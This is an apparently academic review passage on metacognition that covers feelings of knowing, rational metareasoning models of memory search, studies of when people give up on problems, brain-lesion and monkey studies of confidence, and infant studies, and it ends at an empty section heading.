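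Fiacconi and colleagues found that heart rate was more strongly related to feelings of knowing in people who were more sensitive to their own bodily signals. Micah Allen and colleagues had people judge the direction of moving dots and showed them disgusted faces too briefly for them to notice. The faces caused unexpected arousal, which changed how confident people were in their judgments.

These experiments show that bodily changes can contribute to noetic feelings, but they do not show that the feelings require them. Researchers would have to block the bodily signals and find that the feelings disappeared. The experiments also do not establish that the brain uses the signals to predict error. A vibration might make a word seem familiar because people mistake arousal for recognition.

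The rate theory does not depend on bodily cues either. Van de Cruys, in *Affective Value in the Predictive Mind*, argues that changes in error are the fundamental cause of emotion and can occur in any processing, including processing that has nothing to do with the body. Joffily and Coricelli likewise treat predictions about the body and the outside world alike, though they suspect that predictions about the body may be especially important. Fernández Velasco and Loev give the body a larger role, but list it as only one of three sources of cues.

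### Experiments on expected progress

Fernández Velasco and Loev say a study would count strongly against their account if it modelled people's expected rates of error reduction and found that these did not predict how pleasant or intense their feelings were. They acknowledge that such studies are difficult because nobody can observe the brain's predictions directly, and the predictions depend on what each person has learned. Most of the experiments they cite did not attempt this. In one by Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues, people rated claims such as "people's core qualities are fixed" as truer if they had an "aha" experience while solving an anagram. This is good evidence that a feeling of insight can affect an unrelated belief, but misattributed fluency could explain the result as well as error reduction does.

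A 2021 study by Zhi-Wei Li and colleagues came closer to testing the theory. They used a task based on blackjack to create different patterns of suspense and compared models of what people felt. In the best model, suspense was the expectation that important information was about to appear. The study supports the idea that feelings can depend on expected changes in what one knows. But suspense about a card is not an evaluation of one's own thinking, and expecting important information differs from expecting error to fall.

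A more direct test could control how quickly people progress in a memory search. Suppose two people are trying to recall the same eight-letter name, and an experimenter shows both of them the same four letters. One sees three letters and then the fourth, while the other sees one letter and then the remaining three. They end with the same information, so they should feel much the same if pleasantness depends only on how easy the name is to find at that point. If it depends on whether progress is speeding up, the second person should feel better and be more willing to continue. The experimenter would also have to ask how soon each person expected to find the name, since Fernández Velasco and Loev's account concerns expected progress as well as progress so far.

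## When further thought is worth its cost

Someone who expects to make progress on a memory search may still do better to stop, because the answer may not be worth the time needed to find it. In 1991 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald published a theory of this choice, called rational metareasoning, to help computers use limited time well. They treated each step of thought as an action whose benefit must be weighed against the time it takes. If noetic feelings guide thinking, the theory specifies precisely what they should estimate.

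### The value of one more step

The main quantity in the theory is the value of computation, which is the expected improvement in a decision from one more step of thought, minus the cost of the step. In its simplest form:

Value of computation = expected value of the best action after the step − value of the best action now − cost of the step

Suppose a quiz contestant gains 10 points for a right answer, loses 10 for a wrong one and gets nothing for passing. She thinks her guess has a 0.4 chance of being right. Giving it now would score 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2 points on average, so she would do better to pass and score 0. She could also search her memory a little longer, but that would leave less time for other questions and lower her expected score on them by 0.5 points.

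Suppose the search has a 0.3 chance of raising her confidence to 0.9 and will otherwise lower it to about 0.19. Weighted by their probabilities, these two values must average to her present confidence of 0.4, because if she expected her confidence to rise on average, she should already be more confident.

With a confidence of 0.9, answering is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 points. With a confidence of 0.19, she should pass for 0 points. The best action after the search is therefore worth 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 0 = 2.4 points on average. The value of the search is 2.4 − 0 − 0.5 = 1.9 points, so she should keep searching.

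On another question, she also has a guess with a 0.4 chance of being right. But here the search has only a 0.05 chance of raising her confidence to 0.9, and will otherwise lower it to about 0.37. The search is worth 0.05 × 8 − 0.5 = −0.1, so she should pass at once. The search breaks even if its chance of success is 1 in 16.

Her confidence in her guess is the same in both cases, so she can't decide from that alone whether to search. She also needs to know how likely a search is to change her mind. This helps explain why people tend to keep searching when they have a strong feeling of knowing and to stop when they have a strong feeling of rightness. The first feeling suggests that a search will improve on what they have now, and the second suggests that there is little left to improve.

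In *Rational Metareasoning*, a summary of a chapter by Russell and Wefald, Liu (1999) lists two situations in which computing is pointless. In one, the loss from taking more time outweighs the gain, as in the second quiz question. In the other, the computation cannot change the decision. For example, if the contestant is 0.9 confident and a search could only raise this to 0.98 or lower it to 0.7, she will give the same answer either way and will only lose 0.5 points by searching.

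### The cost of working out the value

The formula above covers only the next step, which can be misleading. Suppose the contestant has to recall an opera before she can recall who sang in it, and she loses 0.5 points for each step. Recalling the opera would not by itself change her decision to pass, so the formula gives that step a value of −0.5. But if the two steps together have a 0.3 chance of raising her confidence to 0.9, they are worth 2.4 − 1 = 1.4 points.

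Russell and Wefald's full definition, as *Learning to select computations* (2017) presents it, therefore counts the benefit of a step and the best way of continuing after it, minus the cost of the whole sequence. In 2012 Nicholas Hay and colleagues modelled the problem as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of choices that each affect the next. Here the states are the thinker's beliefs and the actions are steps of thought. Each step has a cost and changes her beliefs, until she stops thinking and does what they favour.

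Finding the best sequence of computational steps is usually too hard to be practical. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that Russell and Wefald recognized this, and that Hay and others considered only immediate gains. Programs that used this shortcut still outperformed those that did not reason about their own computations.

Even the shortcut takes work, because the contestant would have to consider what a search might turn up, how likely each result was and what she would do in each case. By then she could have finished the search. Horvitz and Breese point out in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* that resources used for metareasoning are no longer available for solving the problem. She would also face a regress, because deciding whether this calculation was worth doing would take another calculation, and so on.

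She can avoid the regress if she has already learned to estimate, with little effort, whether a search will succeed. Over the years she has searched her memory for thousands of names, and the searches have succeeded more often when the question seemed familiar or when part of the answer came to mind. If her brain has learned this pattern, a familiar question can produce an estimate almost immediately, without any decision to make one, though the estimate will sometimes be wrong. According to *Do the right thing*, Furcy's (1999) summary of another of their chapters, Russell and Wefald themselves stressed what they called compilation. In artificial intelligence, compiling knowledge means turning it into a form that a system can use without working through the reasoning again.

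The feeling of knowing could plausibly be such an estimate because it comes quickly, relies on cues that take little effort to process and is usually accurate. But it corresponds to only one part of the value of computation, the chance that a search will succeed, which was 0.3 for the first quiz question and 0.05 for the second. The woman trying to name an actor may feel equally sure that she knows the name whether the prize is a thousand pounds or nothing. The value of searching also depends on the prize and on what else she could do with the time. Proust's slot for motivation, which represents how strongly the feeling inclines her to keep searching, is therefore closer to the value of computation than the feeling of knowing is.

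### An optimal model of memory search

*Optimal Metacognitive Control of Memory Recall* (Callaway, Griffiths and colleagues, 2023) uses rational metareasoning to model how long people should search their memories for a word. In the model, a search makes progress in small, irregular steps, and the person recalls the word when total progress reaches a threshold. Stronger memories make faster progress on average. The person doesn't know how strong the memory is, so she has to infer it from her progress so far and the time it has taken.

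Callaway and colleagues identify the feeling of knowing with this changing estimate of the memory's strength. If she starts with almost no idea how strong the memory is, her estimate is her progress divided by the time spent. For example, suppose she gets halfway to a word in the first second and then stalls. Her estimate falls from 0.5 per second after one second to 0.125 after four, so her feeling of knowing weakens even though she has lost no progress.

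At each moment, the person in the model keeps searching if the expected benefit of doing so exceeds the cost. That benefit depends on when she would give up later, so Callaway and colleagues calculated the best policy backwards from the deadline, when no time is left to search.

The model makes two main predictions. First, people should recall strong memories faster than weak ones, which would happen even if nothing were monitoring the search. Second, when people fail to recall a word, they should take longer to give up if their memory of it is stronger. They soon stop searching for a very weak memory because they make so little progress, but with a moderately strong one they make enough progress to justify searching for longer.

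In 1992 Costermans and colleagues found that people reported more confidence in answers they gave quickly. When people failed to find an answer, they reported a stronger feeling of knowing it after longer searches, as in the experiments that Nelson and Narens describe. But they reported this feeling after they had stopped searching, so they might have inferred from the long search that they must have known the answer.

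To rule this out, Callaway and colleagues measured the strength of each memory in advance. Participants saw 40 picture-word pairs for two seconds each. After some arithmetic, they tried twice to recall the word for each picture. In the main test, they earned three cents for a correct word, lost one for a wrong word and could skip without penalty. They had fifteen seconds to respond and earned a tenth of a cent for each second left, whether they answered or skipped, so they earned more by giving up quickly when they were unlikely to recall the word.

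The analysis covered 506 people. They recalled words about a second faster if they had recalled them on both earlier attempts rather than on neither. When they skipped a word, they took about 0.4 seconds longer if they had recalled it on both attempts. A version of the model that stopped searching at random times could not reproduce this delay under any settings.

In a second experiment, 501 people saw two pictures on each trial and could recall the word for either one. Only one picture was visible at a time, and they pressed keys to switch between them. They tended to stay longer with a picture if they had previously recalled its word well, and to leave it sooner if they had recalled the other picture's word well. They were therefore directing their search while it was under way. The model predicted this pattern using the settings from the first experiment, except those for the time people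 need to see a picture and press a key.

The model's numerical predictions matched people's results only moderately well. For example, it predicted that people would recall 67 percent of the words they had got right on only one of the two earlier attempts, but they recalled 56 percent. Callaway and colleagues suggest that people responded less than they should have to the higher reward in the main test.

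The experiments also do not show how people monitor a search. People may have remembered how an earlier attempt had gone instead of sensing progress in the current one. The model assumes that people sense their actual progress perfectly, which conflicts with Koriat's finding that wrong letters strengthen the feeling of knowing as much as right ones. Callaway and colleagues made this assumption because they could not calculate the optimal policy without it. Their results are therefore good evidence that people adjust their searches to their chances of success, but not that they do so by sensing how close they are to recalling the word.

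### Settling for less as time passes

People are usually less confident in answers that took them longer. This conflicts with the standard theory of effort, which goes back to Nelson and Narens. According to that theory, people work on a problem until their confidence reaches a target they have set. If the target is 80 percent, they should be about 80 percent confident in every answer, however long it took.

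The usual explanation for why people are less confident in slower answers is fluency, since they take slowness as a sign that the problem was hard. In *The diminishing criterion model for metacognitive regulation of time investment* (2014), Rakefet Ackerman argued that for complex problems, people require less confidence before answering the longer they have been thinking, and that they also have a limit on how long they will spend.

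Ackerman had people rate their confidence every 15 seconds as they looked for a word that would form a phrase with each of three given words. Their confidence generally rose during the search, but on the hardest problems it stayed low and steady. This is evidence against a simple fluency explanation, in which confidence falls steadily as people spend longer on a problem. Late in the search, people accepted low-confidence answers even when they could say "I don't know" instead. This fits a confidence target that falls over time, though people who set different time limits for different problems might produce a similar pattern.

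Lowering the target during a search can be a good policy. In Callaway and colleagues' model, a long search without success is evidence that the memory is weak, which makes further search less valuable. It may then make sense to accept an answer that would have been worth improving earlier. But under the quiz contestant's scoring, the target should never fall below 0.5, because answering with less confidence than that is worse than passing.

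In *It's Time to Opt Out*, Ackerman (2026) studied when people give up on a problem. In her first two experiments, people completed analogies such as "Chick is to hen as calf is to what?" from four options. They rated their confidence in each answer, then either submitted it, for two points if it was right and minus two if it was wrong, or opted out for none. They opted out of about 13 to 15 percent of the problems, at an average confidence of 30 to 39 percent depending on the group. This average did not depend reliably on how long they had been thinking. Ackerman therefore proposes that people have a fixed confidence level for giving up, as well as a time limit and a confidence level for answering that falls as they think.

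Callaway and colleagues' participants had a stronger feeling of knowing when they gave up later, but they were rating whether they knew a word they had not produced. Ackerman's participants were rating an answer they had already chosen, so the two results need not conflict. As in the quiz example, confidence in a current answer can stay the same while the prospects of a search change.

Ackerman also gave 63 people a starting bonus of 60 pence and took away four pence for each wrong answer they submitted. Right answers earned nothing, so the best policy was to opt out of every problem as fast as possible. Only one person did. On average, the group opted out of 23 percent of the problems, about twice as often as people with the ordinary scoring. The payoffs influenced them, but they may also have wanted to solve the problems or felt that they were supposed to try.

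### Learning what a search is worth

Carruthers and the psychologist David Williams discuss a kind of metacognition they call model-free. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how people, animals and machines learn from reward. A model-based learner predicts what an action will lead to and works out the action's value from that, while a model-free learner just stores a value for each action in each kind of situation and adjusts it after each outcome. In model-free metacognition, mental actions such as searching memory acquire values this second way.

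A common rule for the adjustment is:

New value = old value + a × (payoff − old value)

Here a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the value changes. Suppose a is 0.1 and the quiz contestant starts with a stored value of 0 for searching when a question seems familiar. If a search leads to a right answer, she earns 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 points, and the stored value rises to 0.95. If the next search fails and she passes, she loses 0.5 points, and the value falls to about 0.81.

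Suppose familiar questions are like the first quiz question, where a search has a 0.3 chance of raising her confidence to 0.9. A successful search earns 8 − 0.5 = 7.5 points, averaged over right and wrong answers. The stored value will then come to vary around 0.3 × 7.5 + 0.7 × (−0.5) = 1.9, which is the value of computation from the earlier calculation. She reaches this value without estimating any probabilities or thinking about her memory.

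This makes it plausible that animals could control their thinking well without a theory of mind. Callaway and colleagues also say that simple model-free learning could approximate their optimal policy. For a single memory, that policy is to stop searching when progress falls below a boundary that changes over time.

### Acting as if and representing

A system that follows this boundary behaves as if it had weighed whether further searching was worthwhile. But it only has to check its progress against the boundary, which doesn't require representing what a further search is worth. The good fit of an optimal model therefore does not show that people's brains represent the value of computation.

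The quiz contestant's stored value is a better candidate for a representation, because it varies with what a search is worth, she uses it to choose, and it can be mistaken. If the stakes drop from ten points to one, the search is worth 0.3 × 0.8 − 0.5 = −0.26, but the stored value is still 1.9, so she will keep searching until enough poor results lower it.

Even so, the stored value does not represent how likely she is to remember the answer. A value of 1.9 could come from a 0.3 chance of gaining 8 points or a 0.6 chance of gaining 4, after subtracting the same cost. A feeling of knowing concerns the chance of success, and a brain that stored only the overall value would lack that information.

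Changing the reward without changing the difficulty could show whether a learner has only an overall value for searching or estimates its chance of success separately. With only an overall value, it would have to relearn that value from new searches, while a separate estimate would let it adjust as soon as it learned about the new reward. Ackerman's participants changed how often they opted out when she told them about different payoffs. But adults can use concepts to reason about instructions, so this does not show that a nonconceptual feeling gave them a separate estimate. A better test would be to teach monkeys in a different task that a reward had become less valuable, then see whether they immediately declined more of the memory tests they were likely to fail.

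### Support for the procedural view or a deflation of it

Learning from reward can also count against the procedural view. A rat can learn the value of pressing a lever from reward, and nobody would say that it is evaluating its own cognition. Like Le Pelley's simulations, the model in *Research on animal metacognition* uses only familiar learning principles, yet it meets the usual criteria for metacognition in most opt-out tasks. Meeting those criteria is therefore weak evidence that an animal is monitoring its own mind.

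However, these models attach values to outward responses, such as declining a test when a stimulus is hard to classify. Learning when to search memory would be different. Proust (2019) takes cognitive activity to be activity with an informational goal, and a memory search has such a goal whether or not an answer will earn food. An animal that used a learned value to start or stop a search would therefore be controlling its cognition, even if it had learned that value in the same way a rat learns the value of pressing a lever. Control learned from reward can still be metacognitive. It is harder to tell whether the animal also monitors the search or merely reacts to a familiar stimulus.

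Carruthers and Williams accept some model-free metacognition in animals, but less than Proust does. In *Comparative Metacognition* (2019), they explained supposed monitoring of uncertainty as an estimate of risk. They later argued that curiosity and the signals from a failed memory search involve representations with the content "unknown". They also argued that many animals decide how much mental effort to make by using a signal of how much of their capacity for attention and control is in use. In the quiz example, this signal would help to estimate how much effort a search would take, while a feeling of knowing would help to estimate its chance of success. An effort signal concerns the animal's own cognition and requires no concept of mind, so it supports the general idea of procedural metacognition. It does not show that animals feel uncertain about their memories, because an animal could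 sense how hard it was working without estimating whether it would succeed.

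## Brain damage and illness that separate the feeling from the ability

If the brain uses separate processes to remember and to estimate its chance of remembering, an injury should sometimes damage one and spare the other. A person might remember as well as before but have feelings of knowing that no longer predict what she can recognize. Another might forget most of what she learns but still sense accurately which answers she would recognize.

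### What a dissociation shows

Neuropsychologists call it a dissociation when damage impairs one capacity and leaves another intact. Suppose some patients recognize words as well as healthy people do, but are no more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. These patients have lost something that recognizing words does not require, so recognizing words and evaluating that recognition depend on at least partly different processes.

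This inference can fail when one task is harder than the other. Suppose a single process evaluates both memory and perception, and that evaluating a memory takes 50 units of its capacity while evaluating a perception takes 90. An injury that cuts the capacity from 100 to 60 would impair only the evaluation of perception, even though the same process does both. A double dissociation, in which other patients have the opposite impairment, rules out this explanation, because a patient with too little capacity to evaluate memories could not evaluate perceptions either.

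Another difficulty is that the accuracy of a feeling partly depends on the ability it evaluates. Someone who has learned nothing will get about a quarter of the answers right by luck on a test with four alternatives, but she could not feel which ones were right. Poor memory can therefore be mistaken for an inaccurate feeling of knowing. One remedy, illustrated in Schacter's (1987) review of amnesia, is to test healthy people after a longer delay, when they remember about as little as the patients.

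Patient groups are also usually small, because few people have damage in the relevant part of the brain. Failing to find an impairment in seven people is weak evidence that they have none.

### Feelings of knowing in amnesia

People with amnesia have great difficulty learning new information, although their intelligence and immediate memory are fairly normal. One cause is Korsakoff's syndrome, which results from a severe lack of vitamin B1, usually in people who drink heavily.

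Shimamura and Squire (1986), in *Memory and metamemory*, compared patients who had Korsakoff's syndrome with people receiving electroconvulsive therapy, which can impair memory, and with four people who had amnesia from other causes. The first experiment followed Hart's procedure with general-knowledge questions, except that participants ranked the questions they had missed by how likely they thought they were to recognize the answer. Only the Korsakoff patients' rankings were less accurate than those of the control group.

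People with amnesia often keep much of what they learned before they became ill, so general-knowledge questions may not test the memory they have lost. But Shimamura and Squire found the same pattern in a second experiment, which used sentences that participants had just learned. The other amnesic patients could still tell which sentences they might recognize. Poor memory alone therefore does not explain the Korsakoff patients' inaccurate feelings.

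The most likely explanation is damage to the frontal lobes, which is common in Korsakoff's syndrome. Schacter reports that frontal damage markedly changes how memory works in amnesic patients.

### Damage to the frontal lobes

If this explanation is right, frontal damage should make feelings of knowing less accurate in people who do not have amnesia. *Feeling of knowing in episodic memory* (Maril, Simons and colleagues, 2003) cites two studies that found this, including one by Jeri Janowsky and colleagues (1989). The impairment appeared after a long delay. People's memories are weaker by then, so frontal damage may impair the feeling most when memory is also weak. Korsakoff patients have both frontal damage and weak memory. Damage to the temporal lobes, by contrast, did not seem to make feelings of knowing less accurate.

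Later studies narrowed the area. In 2004 David Schnyer and colleagues linked inaccurate feelings of knowing to damage in the right medial prefrontal cortex, near the midline at the front of the brain. Schnyer, Nicholls and Verfaellie (2005), in *The Role of VMPC in Metamemorial Judgments of Content Retrievability*, interpreted that study as suggesting that the lower part of this region plays a critical role. Mandana Modirrousta and Lesley Fellows also concluded in 2008 that the medial prefrontal cortex has a selective role in feelings of knowing.

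These studies share a weakness. Fleming, Ryu and colleagues (2014) point out in *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions* that the prefrontal cortex also contributes to remembering. Patients might therefore predict their recognition badly because they remember less, or remember differently.

### Dots and words

Fleming and colleagues designed their own study to avoid this problem. They tested seven people with damage to the anterior prefrontal cortex (at the very front of the brain), eleven with temporal lobe damage, and nineteen healthy people. All the patients had undergone surgery for tumours or epilepsy at least six months earlier.

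In the perceptual task, participants saw two circles of dots for 0.7 seconds and decided which had more. The computer made the next trial harder after two right answers in a row and easier after a mistake, which kept everyone's accuracy about the same. In the memory task, they studied 50 words for 30 to 90 seconds, then saw pairs of words and picked the one from the list. In both tasks, they rated their confidence from 1 to 6 after each answer.

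The measure of evaluation was a ratio, meta-*d′*/*d′*. The lower term, *d′*, measures how well a person tells the two alternatives apart. The upper term is the *d′* that an ideal evaluator would need in order to separate right answers from wrong ones as well as this person's confidence does. A ratio of 1 means that her confidence is as informative as her performance allows, and a ratio of 0.5 means that it is half as informative. Because the ratio takes performance into account, a patient does not get a low score just for finding the task difficult. The groups' averages were:

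| | Anterior prefrontal damage | Temporal lobe damage | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dots: percent correct | 65.9 | 65.6 | 64.6 |
| Dots: evaluation ratio | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Words: percent correct after one minute of study | 70.1 | 72.8 | 75.8 |
| Words: evaluation ratio | 1.04 | 0.92 | 1.09 |

The patients with prefrontal damage judged the dots as well as the other participants did, and their average confidence was about the same, but their confidence was a much poorer guide to which of their answers were right. When the task used words instead of dots, the patients' confidence was about as good a guide as it could be.

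There is fairly strong evidence that these patients evaluated their perception worse than healthy people did, but only borderline evidence that they did worse than the temporal lobe group. The evidence that they evaluated their memory normally is weaker. With seven patients, the true average could plausibly have been between 0.78 and 1.29, so a moderate impairment is possible. They might also have had an impairment just after surgery and recovered. Still, the gap between these patients and healthy people was significantly larger for dots than for words.

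Because this is a single dissociation, a difference in difficulty between the two tasks could explain it, as Fleming and colleagues acknowledge. They think this is unlikely because patients made the same kinds of choice and rating in both tasks. To rule it out, researchers would need to find patients who evaluate their perception well and their memory badly.

It is also unclear what the patients had lost. Fleming and colleagues suggest that the anterior prefrontal cortex may represent confidence explicitly, or that it may keep a person's standards stable from one rating to the next. If it keeps standards stable, patients might still feel surer about some dot judgments than others, as healthy people do, but rate the same feeling 3 on one trial and 5 on another. They used the same scale well for words, so they would have lost only the standard they had learned for dots. People may also use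 different cues in the two tasks, such as speed for the dots and what comes to mind for the words, and the damage may have affected only one set of cues.

The normal scores for words may differ from the impaired feelings of knowing found in studies of frontal damage because the tasks were different. A feeling of knowing is a prediction, whereas these participants were rating answers they had already given. Fleming and Dolan (2012), in *The neural basis of metacognitive ability*, had proposed that predictions may depend on the medial prefrontal cortex and ratings of past performance on areas further to the side. If so, an injury could impair a person's sense of whether she will recognize a name but not her sense of whether she has just picked the right one. The lesions in the 2014 study varied too much to test this.

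### Switching off parts of a monkey's brain

Experimenters can choose which part of a monkey's brain to disable and compare the same animal's behaviour with that part working and with it disabled. In 2017 Kentaro Miyamoto and colleagues did this with monkeys that judged whether they had seen a picture in an earlier series. After each judgment, the monkey chose between a risky bet, which earned a large reward only if the judgment was right, and a safe bet, which earned a small reward. This choice serves the same purpose as a confidence rating.

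The experimenters temporarily silenced one of two prefrontal areas in monkeys. Silencing area 9 made the monkeys' bets a poorer guide to their accuracy for pictures from early in the series, and silencing part of area 6 did the same for recent pictures. In both cases, the monkeys recognized the pictures as well as before. This is a double dissociation between two kinds of evaluation. Because the effect is immediate and temporary, slow reorganization of the brain cannot explain it. The experiment also provides causal evidence, unlike recordings of confidence-related activity in rats.

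Kwok, Cai and Buckley (2019) found in *Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex* that monkeys' evaluation of their memories depended on an upper, outer part of the prefrontal cortex, but not on the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies above the eyes. They point out that brain-imaging studies of people had associated the prefrontal cortex more with evaluating perception than with evaluating memory. The monkey results are evidence against a strict division of that kind.

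A monkey that bets badly may have lost its sense of how good its memory is, or it may have kept that sense but lost the learned connection between a weak memory and the safe bet. Normal recognition does not distinguish these possibilities, because recognizing a picture requires neither the sense nor the connection.

### Familiarity in the wrong place

In déjà vu, a person feels that she has lived through the present situation before, although she knows she has not. She may walk into a hotel lobby in a city she has never visited and feel sure for a few seconds that she has stood there already.

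One explanation for déjà vu is that a scene resembles an earlier one that the person fails to recall. In 2012 Anne Cleary and colleagues had people explore virtual scenes, some of which had the same layout as an earlier scene but contained different things. When people failed to recall the earlier scene, they reported déjà vu more often if the layouts matched. A lobby might likewise feel familiar because its desk, stairs and plants are arranged like those in a dentist's waiting room, even if the person has never been in the lobby before.

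A feeling of familiarity can also arise without a familiar object. Fabrice Bartolomei and colleagues reported in 2004 that electrical stimulation of the cortex near the hippocampus sometimes caused déjà vu in people with epilepsy, even though nothing in their surroundings had become easier to process.

People with persistent déjà vécu, a rare condition in which they almost constantly feel that they have lived through events before, tend to accept the feeling, whereas most people with déjà vu reject it at once. In 2005 Chris Moulin and colleagues described two such patients with dementia. One gave up newspapers and television because he felt he had seen everything already. When his wife asked what would happen next in a programme he claimed to have seen, he said he could not know because he had a memory problem.

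His feeling guided what he did, as Proust's theory predicts, although it carried no information about what he had seen. His correct belief about his memory neither weakened the feeling nor stopped him from acting on it. Conceptual and procedural metacognition can therefore conflict in the same person. *Thinking about thinking*, a meta-analysis of brain-imaging studies, notes mixed results for Alzheimer's disease, with some studies finding better insight than patients' performance would suggest and others finding worse.

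### Recognition without familiarity

A person with Capgras delusion believes that an impostor has replaced someone close to him, often his wife. He agrees that the woman looks exactly like his wife, so he can still recognize the face. Hadyn Ellis and Andrew Young proposed in 1990 that the face no longer produces the usual emotional response, and that the patient explains the missing response by supposing that she is someone else.

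When healthy people see a familiar face, their palms sweat slightly more than they do for a stranger's. In 1997 Ellis and colleagues found no such difference in five people with Capgras delusion. Daniel Tranel and Antonio Damasio had reported the opposite pattern in 1985 in people with prosopagnosia, who sweated more at familiar faces even though they could not identify them. Together these results form a double dissociation between identifying a face and responding to it physically.

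The bodily response differs from a feeling of familiarity, however, because the patients with prosopagnosia had the response even though the faces did not seem familiar to them. A missing response also does not always cause the delusion. Tranel and colleagues later described people with damage to the lower medial frontal lobes who also lacked the response but recognized familiar faces without suspecting an impostor. A patient with Capgras delusion must therefore have some further problem, perhaps with rejecting an implausible idea.

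It is also doubtful that the feeling he lacks is noetic. It may be the sense of having seen the face before, which bears on whether he has recognized someone. But it may instead be the warmth he used to feel towards his wife, which is an emotion about her and doesn't evaluate anything he has done.

A better example of a missing noetic feeling may be a patient known as RB, whom Stanley Klein and Shaun Nichols described in 2012. Perrin, Michaelian and Sant'Anna report in *The phenomenology of remembering is an epistemic feeling* that he could recall past events in detail and knew that his memories came from having experienced them, but had no sense that the events belonged to his own past. They argue that remembering normally includes a feeling with several parts: a sense that the event is past, that it happened to oneself, and that one's experience of it caused the memory. If so, RB had lost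 only one part. But the evidence is mainly his own description, and the philosopher Rebecca Roache has disputed Klein and Nichols's interpretation of it.

### Separate processes and what they represent

The strongest cases, Miyamoto's monkeys and Fleming's patients, make it hard to maintain that evaluating a memory or perception is just part of having it. They support the view that evaluation needs its own mechanism, but not the view that this mechanism uses only indirect cues. A fuel gauge measures fuel directly, yet it can break while the tank is full. Greely could likewise say that an injury has damaged a person's access to her memories but not the memories themselves.

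The cases also do not settle the disagreement between Proust and Carruthers. Patients in these studies rated how likely they were to recognize an answer or how sure they were of it, which people can do by using concepts of memory and error. An inaccurate rating might come from a fault in the feeling or in the judgment based on it. Carruthers could accept that frontal damage impairs evaluation but argue that it does so by impairing people's ability to think about their own minds.

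Researchers could test whether patients who can no longer judge their memory accurately also lose control of it, by measuring how long they search for a word as well as what they say about it. In Callaway and colleagues' experiments, healthy people searched longer before giving up on words they had learned better. If patients whose ratings had become useless still did this, they would have kept some control of memory.

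Even that result would not show what the surviving signal represents. Different parts of the visual system process colour and motion, and neither part represents the mind. Similarly, a brain area that evaluates memories could be separate from the areas used for remembering and still represent only that a picture was probably in the series, or that a bet will probably pay off.

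## Self-evaluation in infants before concepts of mind

Infants can't rate their confidence as patients can, so researchers have to study infants' behavior. If infants regulate their own remembering before they can attribute mental states to anyone, this regulation does not require concepts of mental states.

The argument's premises are that infants evaluate their own cognition and that they lack concepts of mind. Psychologists long doubted the first premise because young children are poor at answering questions about their own minds. In a 1977 study by Wellman using Hart's procedure, for example, third graders were better than first graders, and first graders better than kindergartners, at predicting which names of drawings they would recognize. But Goupil and Kouider (2016), in *Behavioral and Neural Indices of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Preverbal Infants*, argued that young children may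 be able to evaluate their thinking and have trouble only with reporting it. They tested this with methods adapted from animal research.

### Persisting with a choice

In Goupil and Kouider's first experiment, 29 infants aged 18 months watched an experimenter hide a toy in one of two opaque boxes. A curtain then blocked their view for 3, 6, 9 or 12 seconds. When it opened, the infant pointed to a box, and the experimenter pushed that box forward for the infant to search. The toy was in a pocket the infant could not reach, so even infants who chose correctly found nothing. Goupil and Kouider used the time each infant spent searching as a measure of confidence.

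Infants searched longer after choosing the right box than after choosing the wrong one, but only when the delay was 3 seconds. This was also the only delay at which they chose the right box significantly more often than chance.

In a second experiment, 22 infants of the same age looked for a biscuit. On about half the trials, only an adult could open the box they chose. The infant could then either ask her caregiver to open it or switch to the other box. After the 3-second delay, infants were more likely to stay with their choice if it was right and to switch if it was wrong. After the 12-second delay, there was no such difference.

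The third experiment tested 55 infants aged 12 months, who were too young to point reliably. A face flashed on the left or right of a screen for 50 to 300 milliseconds, with patterns that made it harder to see. The infant's first look left or right counted as her choice. After a wait, the face reappeared in the same place with music and blinking stars. Infants chose the correct side more often than chance, and kept looking for longer after a correct choice, only when the first flash had lasted at least 200 milliseconds.

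Goupil and Kouider also recorded electrical activity from the infants' scalps. In adults, a negative change in voltage called the error-related negativity occurs about 100 milliseconds after a mistake. The infants had a similar response about 400 milliseconds after their first look. It was larger after wrong looks than after right ones, but only when the face had been visible for long enough.

This is evidence that the infants' brains detected errors without outside feedback, but not that the infants felt they had made a mistake. Even in adults, researchers still disagree about whether the error-related negativity reflects awareness of an error, as Gliga and Southgate (2016) point out in their commentary *Metacognition*. When adults consciously notice a mistake, a second, positive change in voltage follows. Goupil and Kouider did not find it in infants, though the infants' eye movements could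 have hidden it.

### Asking a parent for help

Goupil, Romand-Monnier and Kouider (2016), in *Infants ask for help when they know they don’t know*, gave 80 infants aged 20 months a similar task with a hidden toy. On some trials, the experimenter hid the toy behind the curtain, so the infant could not know where it was. Half the infants had learned in two training trials that if they looked at their parent, the parent would push the correct box forward. The others did not get this training, and their parents did not respond.

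Infants who could ask for help finding a hidden toy pointed to the right box 66 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for infants who could not ask. They asked more often when they had not seen the toy being hidden. When they had seen it, they asked more often after longer delays. But 14 of the 40 infants who could ask never did, and these infants were right only 56 percent of the time.

The table gives approximate effect sizes for both studies, calculated from the reported test statistics. The first four are in standard deviations of the within-infant difference, and the last is in standard deviations between infants.

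| Age | Infants analysed | Finding | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 29 | Longer search after a right choice | 0.4 |
| 18 months | 22 | Staying with a right choice more often than a wrong one | 0.5 |
| 12 months | 55 | Longer look after a right choice, with a visible face | 0.4 |
| 12 months | 44 | Larger brain response after a wrong choice, with a visible face | 0.4 |
| 20 months | 78 | More accurate pointing when help was available | 0.5 |

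These effects are moderate, the groups were small, and each infant completed only a few trials with the boxes. Goupil and colleagues also excluded 51 of the infants they tested at 20 months, 21 of them because they did not point during training, so the results may not apply to all infants of that age.

Goupil and colleagues considered whether the chance to interact with a parent had simply made infants try harder. They argued that greater effort would have produced more right answers, whereas asking for help when uncertain would reduce only the wrong ones. They found fewer wrong answers and no change in the number of right ones.

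However, an infant who has forgotten where the toy is will still guess correctly about half the time. Suppose she remembers four locations out of ten and guesses the rest, getting seven right and three wrong. If she asks for help on four of the trials she has forgotten, she should lose about two right answers and two wrong ones. Her accuracy would rise from 70 to 83 percent, but she would give fewer right answers. The infants gave as many right answers as the control group, which suggests that they may have been trying harder as well as asking for help when uncertain. The result could also be due to chance.

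### Preschool children who skip questions

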